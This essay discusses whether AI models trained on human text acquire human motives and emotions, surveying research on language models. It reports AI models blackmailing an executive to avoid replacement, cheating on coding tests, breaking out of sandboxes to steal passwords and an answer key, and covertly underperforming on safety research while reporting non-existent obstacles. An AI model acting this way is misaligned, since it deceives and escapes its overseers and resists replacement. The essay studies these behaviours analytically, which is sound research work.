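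Sloman and Croucher seem to be right that any system with many motives, limited time and a dangerous environment will sometimes suffer needless disturbance, whatever its origin. Making a whole class of ideas available at once may also be less primitive than McCarthy thought, because a mind that can't examine its memories one by one has to retrieve them in groups.

McCarthy has the better case on how much disturbance is needed and how long it should last. A false alarm might interrupt a fast robot for a hundredth of a second, after which it could reset its fear variable to zero. A person's heart may keep pounding for minutes after the danger has passed. The arguments of Simon, Sloman and Nayebi don't require that delay. It seems to arise because the human body uses slow chemicals to prepare for fighting or running away.

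An architecture like Sloman and Croucher's makes it likely that a robot will have *some* emotions in their sense, but which ones depends on the robot's motives, and those may differ from human ones as much as McCarthy supposed. Jealousy, for example, needs a rival and something to lose to them, so a robot that wanted no one's affection would not be jealous, however easily its motives interrupted one another. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, also on If Anyone Builds It, similarly argues that AIs are unlikely to have human emotions, even though these are useful and sometimes critical in the human brain. For instance, people often investigate things because they are curious, but a machine could investigate something because it had calculated that the information would be worth the effort.

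Whether mechanisms like emotions are the best way to do this work is partly an engineering question. Scheutz, in *The Affect Dilemma for Artificial Agents*, argues that they can help an agent make a good enough decision when it lacks the time or computing power to find the best one. He proposes building agents with and without them and comparing the two to see whether they do better than other methods. He also rejects McCarthy's social argument. An elderly patient whom a robot helps out of bed will expect some sympathy if she shows pain, and may conclude from a blank response that the robot doesn't care. Scheutz therefore thinks that leaving emotion out also harms people, though he concedes that giving machines genuine emotions could make them suffer.

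McCarthy's claim that human-like emotions would take a special effort also assumes that programmers write a machine's mechanisms by hand. If they do, leaving out the gates and the fear variable is easier than including them. Leaving them out may not be easier when a network learns its own mechanisms from examples of human behaviour.

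## Whether machines trained on human text acquire human motives

McCarthy assumed that programmers decide a machine's motives, but nobody writes a language model's motives by hand. Any motives it has come from its training, which can shape them at three stages.

In pre-training, a network learns to predict what comes next in a huge body of text, mostly written by humans. In post-training, developers train it further on conversations until it answers like a helpful assistant. Post-training now includes much reinforcement learning, in which a grader, often another program, scores the network's attempts at tasks such as coding problems. Reinforcement learning can teach habits that appear in no human text, so it is best treated as a separate stage.

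Suppose a model that handles a company's email learns that a new system will replace it, and threatens to expose an executive's affair. This looks very human, but there are at least three possible explanations:

| Explanation | Why the model resorts to blackmail | What should stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of humans | Cornered people in stories do it | Different training text, or a character who wouldn't stoop to it |
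| Instrumental reasoning | It can't finish its task once someone replaces it | A replacement that will finish the task just as well |
| By-product of rewards | Training rewarded it for getting past obstacles | Different rewards, or a setting unlike the rewarded tasks |

These can be true together. A model may well have learned from human writing how to reason about means and ends.

### What prediction teaches

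A network predicts human text better if it models what people want. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself. The pre-trained network behind Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of Anthropic's models, continued the story with David writing a lukewarm reference. A network that did not model David's desire for the job would have had no basis for predicting this.

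A novelist can write a convincing murderer without wanting to kill anyone. Similarly, pre-training enables a network to portray many motives, but as far as anyone can tell, it doesn't make the network pursue any particular one.

Machines trained on human text copy some of the ways people talk about desires without acquiring the desires. When someone asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 why humans crave sugar, it wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies", though it has never eaten anything. The craving is an accident of human history, and the model has not acquired it.

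Goals can also come from fiction. Marks and colleagues wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, a phrase about not revealing its secret goal, and the model continued by giving the goal as making paperclips. Paperclips have long been the standard example of a pointless goal in stories about AI takeover, and the model's later training probably didn't reward an interest in them. Instrumental reasoning can't explain the choice either, because it doesn't supply final goals. The remaining explanation is that the model was imitating the imaginary machines in those stories.

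If a tendency comes from text, changing the text should change it. Marks and colleagues report that Tice and colleagues tested this in 2026. The finished assistant behaved worse when they added more descriptions of badly behaved AI systems to the pre-training text, and better when they added descriptions of well-behaved ones.

### How post-training picks a character

Marks and colleagues argue that post-training mostly selects one character, the Assistant, from those the network can already portray, and refines it. On this view, each training example is evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is.

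In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code in answer to ordinary requests, and the models began to express a wish to harm humans. This could happen if each training example serves as evidence about the Assistant's character. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the network initially assigns a 99 per cent probability to the Assistant being decent and 1 per cent to its being malicious. A decent assistant slips a security hole into 2 per cent of its code, and a malicious one into 80 per cent. Each insecure example then multiplies the odds of malice by 80/2, or 40. One example raises the probability of malice from 1 to about 29 per cent, and a second raises it to about 94 per cent.

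If the user had *asked* for insecure code, a decent assistant would have been as likely to write it as a malicious one, so writing it would not have been evidence of malice. Experiments bear this out. When researchers added such a request to the training examples, the models wrote the same code but no longer became broadly malicious.

Evidence from inside the networks suggests the same. In OpenAI's GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a pattern of activity that increased after this kind of training. When they turned it up or down, the bad behaviour strengthened or weakened. The same pattern was active when the model read quotations from morally dubious characters. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes similar patterns that control other character traits.

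Updating on evidence can't fully explain the effects of post-training, though, because a small share of the patterns in post-trained models is absent from the pre-trained network. That share was under 1 per cent in one study that Marks and colleagues cite.

If this account is roughly right, developers who reward one trait also get the motives and other traits that go with it in human writing, much as breeders who selected foxes for tameness also got foxes that could follow a pointing finger. McCarthy's advice to leave out humanlike emotions also becomes harder to follow. Marks and colleagues warn that if developers train an assistant to deny having emotions, the network may infer that the assistant is a character who has emotions and lies about them.

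### Do the preferences hang together?

A character with motives should at least make consistent choices. *Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, tested whether a single utility function could describe each language model's choices across many scenarios. The fit was better for more capable models, which the researchers took as evidence that value systems emerge without anyone programming them.

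A utility function rules out circular preferences. If a model prefers A to B and B to C, it must prefer A to C. Someone who chooses between each pair by tossing a coin has eight possible sets of answers, two of which are circular, so one random set in four is inconsistent with a utility function. Random answers about hundreds of outcomes would contain many circular preferences.

Consistency alone proves little. A program that always picks the option that comes first in the alphabet is perfectly consistent, but it doesn't want anything. A model's choices should also stay the same when the question is reworded, and often they don't. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell tested leading models on questions about cultural values and found that the models' preferences shifted with the format of the question. Their questions differed from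 Mazeika's, so both results can be right. A model might firmly prefer not to defraud pensioners but have no settled view on how much a society should value individualism.

Marks and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5's preferences without asking about them. They gave it an unfinished message from a user who offers it one of two tasks and tosses a coin to decide which. The message stopped just before the result. In one version, heads meant working out the odds of rolling a seven with two dice, and tails meant helping to poison a city's water supply. The model continued with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Across 50 versions with different tasks, and with heads and tails swapped, it consistently favoured the result that led to the task it preferred. The pre-trained network gave each result about an even chance.

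So the preference came from post-training, and imitating how coins fall in human text can't explain it. The kind of preference is less clear. It could be a by-product of rewards for refusing harmful requests, in which case the bias should weaken when both tasks are harmless and the model merely likes one more. If the model were trying to get a task it likes better, the bias should disappear when the model is told that someone has already chosen the task and the coin is just for fun.

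### Turning an emotion up or down

A preference is better evidence of a motive if researchers can find something inside the network that produces it. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for such causes in Claude Sonnet 4.5:

1. They listed 171 words for emotions and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each, in which a character feels that emotion.
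2. They ran the stories back through the model and averaged its internal activity over all the stories for one emotion.
3. They subtracted the average over all the emotions, and removed patterns that also varied in emotionally neutral text.

This left a characteristic pattern for each emotion, called an "emotion vector". The vectors respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. For example, when a user mentions taking Tylenol for back pain, the "afraid" vector becomes more active as the stated dose rises to a dangerous level, even though only the number in the message changes.

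To connect the vectors with preferences, they asked the model to choose between every pair of 64 activities, in both orders, and gave each activity an Elo rating, as for chess players. If one activity is rated *d* points above another, the model should choose it with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2465, formatting data into tables 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583. Activities tended to score higher when the "blissful" vector was more active as the model read about them (correlation 0.71), and lower when the "hostile" vector was more active (−0.74).

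They then steered the network by adding an emotion vector to its internal activity while it read half of the activities. "Blissful" raised the ratings by 212 points on average and "hostile" lowered them by 303. If two activities had equal ratings beforehand, the model would choose the steered one about 77 per cent of the time with "blissful" and about 15 per cent with "hostile". Across 35 emotions, those associated with higher ratings in the first experiment tended to raise ratings in the second.

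The vectors therefore affect what the model chooses, but steering may work by changing how the model interprets the activity. If someone adds a hostility vector to the words "format a spreadsheet", the model may interpret the task as hostile. A person would also turn down a hostile task, without any change in what they want.

Blackmail is a harder test because it takes several steps. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, recall that in 2025 models across the industry sometimes used blackmail in fictional scenarios like the one with the company email. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) reports that an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 22 per cent of the time, though the released version rarely does. Steering the model towards "desperate" raised the rate, and steering it towards "calm" lowered it.

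The effect of anger suggests that calculation isn't the only cause of the blackmail. Moderate steering towards anger increased blackmail, but under strong steering the model told the whole company about the affair, which threw away its only means of pressure. An agent that was only working out how to survive would not do that, though a furious person might. But strong steering pushes a network into states it would rarely reach by itself, so this result doesn't rule out instrumental reasoning in the 22 per cent of unsteered runs that ended in blackmail. A better test would be to tell the model that its replacement has the same goal and will do the job equally well. The blackmail should then stop if it served the goal, but would probably continue if the model was copying how cornered people behave.

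Anthropic also gave the model coding tasks with requirements it couldn't honestly meet. The "desperate" vector's activation rose with each failure, peaked as the model considered a trick that would pass the tests without solving the problem, and fell once the trick had worked. Higher activation led to more cheating, sometimes while the model's writing sounded perfectly calm.

The model's emotion vectors come from pre-training, and post-training changed how readily they activate, with "broody" and "reflective" becoming more active and "enthusiastic" less. Human traits don't all carry over equally. Sofroniew and colleagues expect that the network also represents hunger and tiredness, but assistants seldom express these outside role-play, whereas they often express enthusiasm and frustration.

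### Emotions or situations?

Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, suggests that the network may instead represent situations, such as having few options left or being under observation, and then do what usually follows in them. People describe situations in emotional language, so a search for emotions would find something whether the network represents emotions or only situations. For example, a representation labeled "desperate" might be the part of the network's representation of "no way out" that overlaps with the human word.

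Peiris cites Anthropic's published tests of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, in which desperation came before cheating, but positive emotions made destructive actions more likely and negative ones made them less likely. In one episode, the model failed at an impossible proof, settled on a trivial trick and briefly doubted it. Activity on its "hopeful" and "satisfied" vectors then rose as it presented a wrong answer. Peiris finds this odd if the vectors are emotions, since the model had achieved nothing, but natural if they track the situation of handing in finished work.

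I don't think these observations favour situations as much as Peiris suggests.

People also cheat when desperate and act rashly when elated, and most people who hand in a wrong proof feel pleased with it until someone finds the mistake. Peiris fairly replies that a theory that can assign a different emotion to every episode is very hard to refute.

Peiris proposes a test that could decide between the two. The Mythos researchers examined two episodes in which the model hid what it was doing, but they published no emotion readings for them. Using another method, which splits the network's activity into many separate features, they found features for concealment and for avoiding suspicion. Peiris suggests running the emotion vectors on the same episodes. If their readings show little change while the concealment features are strongly active, the emotion vectors are missing what drives the behaviour.

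The answer matters a good deal for anyone who hopes to detect misbehaviour by monitoring for desperation, but less for McCarthy's claim. A network that has learned from human writing how desperate people act has still picked up a human tendency, whether or not we call it an emotion.

### What a grader teaches

Reinforcement learning can make a model want a high score, a motive that is in neither the human text nor the developers' plans. Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception, came across a simple case. They asked a model for a random odd number, but a stray block of data indicated that a grader would reward even ones. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

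To measure this tendency, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues trained two copies of a model on invented articles and textbooks (*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, 2026). The first copy read that graders reward a compact way of writing loops in code, while OpenAI's leadership prefers the long way. The second read the reverse. The "grader gap" is how much more often the first copy uses the compact form than the second. If the first used it 70 per cent of the time and the second 30 per cent, the gap would be 40 points in the graders' favour. The gap would be zero for a model that ignored both preferences and negative for one that followed the leadership's.

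They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow during the run, while the gaps between other authorities, such as users and the leadership, stayed small. The late version's honesty also depended much more on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty. To check the method, they measured a model that Redwood Research had deliberately trained to cheat. Its gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training.

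This is fairly good evidence that the motive is a by-product of rewards. All the o3 versions were trained on the same human text, so imitation alone can't explain why the gap grew. The motive could still be instrumental, because a model might please the grader to protect some other goal from being trained away. Højmark and colleagues say their measure doesn't separate these two explanations.

An experiment at Anthropic comes closer to separating them. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large model on 80 sets of tasks they knew it could cheat on. In simulated tests, the model then broke out of its restricted environment, stole passwords and attacked other organisations' computers to get an answer key. Before this training, it never made such attacks. Where there was no clear grader, though, the trained model behaved well, and the researchers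 found no sign that it tried to preserve itself or cared about its score on any later task.

Each explanation predicts different behavior. If training had made the model adopt the character of a human villain, it should have behaved badly in general, as Betley's models did after learning to write insecure code. If it had wanted high scores as part of a long-term plan, it should have tried to survive to collect more of them. Its actual behavior best fits the explanation that it was a narrow by-product of training. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* adds that researchers could get the model to drop its ethics on other requests by telling it that a grader would score its responses.

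One result doesn't settle the question, because Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, also at Anthropic, had reported in 2025 that learning to cheat on coding tasks made a model misbehave much more widely. Nobody has shown which difference between the two experiments explains their different results. Training the same starting model on the same tasks, with and without text that presents cheating as wicked, would help show how much the model's idea of a cheater's character affects its behavior.

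### Wants without a human counterpart

Qi and colleagues' model seems to have wanted only a high score on the task in front of it. Many students care only about marks too, but a student who breaks into an office to steal an exam wants the mark for a further purpose, usually a degree, and so also wants to avoid being caught or expelled. People rarely put so much effort into a goal while caring so little about the future.

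Marks and colleagues use a thought experiment to describe another possibility, which has no human equivalent and which nobody has observed. Suppose a network can portray Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers reward it for denying any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to portray an Alice who lies, or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, the system as a whole deceives the user, but neither character does, and someone who examined either character's motives would find nothing wrong.

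*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* describes a more general worry, that training produces a tangle of inhuman drives which happened to earn rewards and could be catastrophic in a more powerful system. The evidence so far shows one or two such drives rather than a tangle, but it may miss others because researchers mostly search networks for traits that already have human names. Asking a language model about its feelings wouldn't help, since its answers come in human words whatever produces them.

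The balance between the human and inhuman parts could change as developers use more reinforcement learning. Marks and colleagues had not noticed the Assistant's character becoming a worse guide to behaviour during 2025, when the use of reinforcement learning grew substantially, but they think this could happen. OpenAI has found that reasoning about whether a situation is a test increased during reinforcement learning in o3 and newer models.

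### Less effort on safety research

In November 2026 OpenAI published *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, about an unintended tendency in its model GPT-6 Astra. The company's researchers had noticed the model abandoning working solutions and reporting obstacles that didn't exist. They then gave it pairs of matched coding tasks that differed in whether the names and comments described the work as research on AI safety or on AI capabilities. It completed about 10 per cent of the graded items under the safety description and about 16 per cent under the capabilities description. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no difference.

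The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* that the gap was 6 points at first and 5 after the researchers excluded open refusals. It was still 4.7 after they also excluded cases where the model's written reasoning showed a decision to hold back help. It fell to 0.75 when they excluded every case where that reasoning contained even a brief ethical doubt. The doubts clearly accompany the lost effort but may not cause it. The most worrying tasks probably provoke both, so excluding cases with doubts also excludes those tasks.

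All three explanations are still possible:

- **Imitation.** Employees who dislike an assignment and don't want a confrontation often drag their feet. Marcus Williams, whose comments Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, suggests something of this kind, that the model finds the tasks dubious but doesn't want to refuse openly. If so, it should also drag its feet on other work that makes people uneasy, such as writing a misleading advertisement.
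- **Instrumental reasoning.** A model might hold back research that could lead developers to change it or its successors. OpenAI found no evidence of such a strategy. The effort should then drop most on research that threatens the model's own goals, and hardly at all on equally unsavoury work that doesn't.
- **By-product of rewards.** The gap grew from almost nothing to 6 points during reinforcement learning. According to IT之家, one of the graders in that training also tended, in certain tests, to score quiet underperformance above either refusing or doing the work in full. Repeating the training without that grader would show whether it was responsible.

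Telling the model to be careful widened the gap by half, which fits excessive caution better than a plan. But OpenAI didn't find the exact cause. Growth during reinforcement learning doesn't rule out imitation either, because rewards can strengthen a habit the network first learned from people.

### Is it only playing a role?

A sceptic can accept all these experiments and still deny that the models have motives, because an actor can play Hamlet without wanting to kill anyone. In 2023 Murray Shanahan and colleagues recommended thinking of conversational AI systems as playing roles. *LLMs roleplay characters* gives a popular version of this idea, in which most developers specified how an assistant should behave and left the network to infer what sort of person would behave that way. On the strictest version of this view, the wants belong to a fictional character, and the network only predicts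 what such a character would write.

The obvious reply is that a model's role-play, unlike an actor's, can have real effects. When a model with access to real computers plays a thief, it takes real passwords. A role that controls what a system does serves as its motivational structure. McCarthy would have had little reason to object to this, since he was willing to say that a thermostat believes the room is too cold.

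The sceptic's better argument is that a role can end. Hamlet's wishes don't influence the actor after the performance, and something similar often happens with language models. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual markers of a conversation, it continued the text as if the request were a fragment of a computer file, much as a pre-trained network would, instead of writing a poem.

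But the Assistant's preferences affected the coin tosses even though these took place outside its part of the conversation. Marks and colleagues suggest several explanations. The network itself may have acquired the preferences, the Assistant's traits may have spread to everything the network writes, or the network may have learned to predict stories that turn out as the Assistant would like. If researchers could weaken the Assistant's character inside the network, they could repeat the coin tosses to tell these explanations apart. If the bias vanished along with the character, the sceptic would be right that the preference belonged to the character, though any harm the system did while playing that character would still be real.
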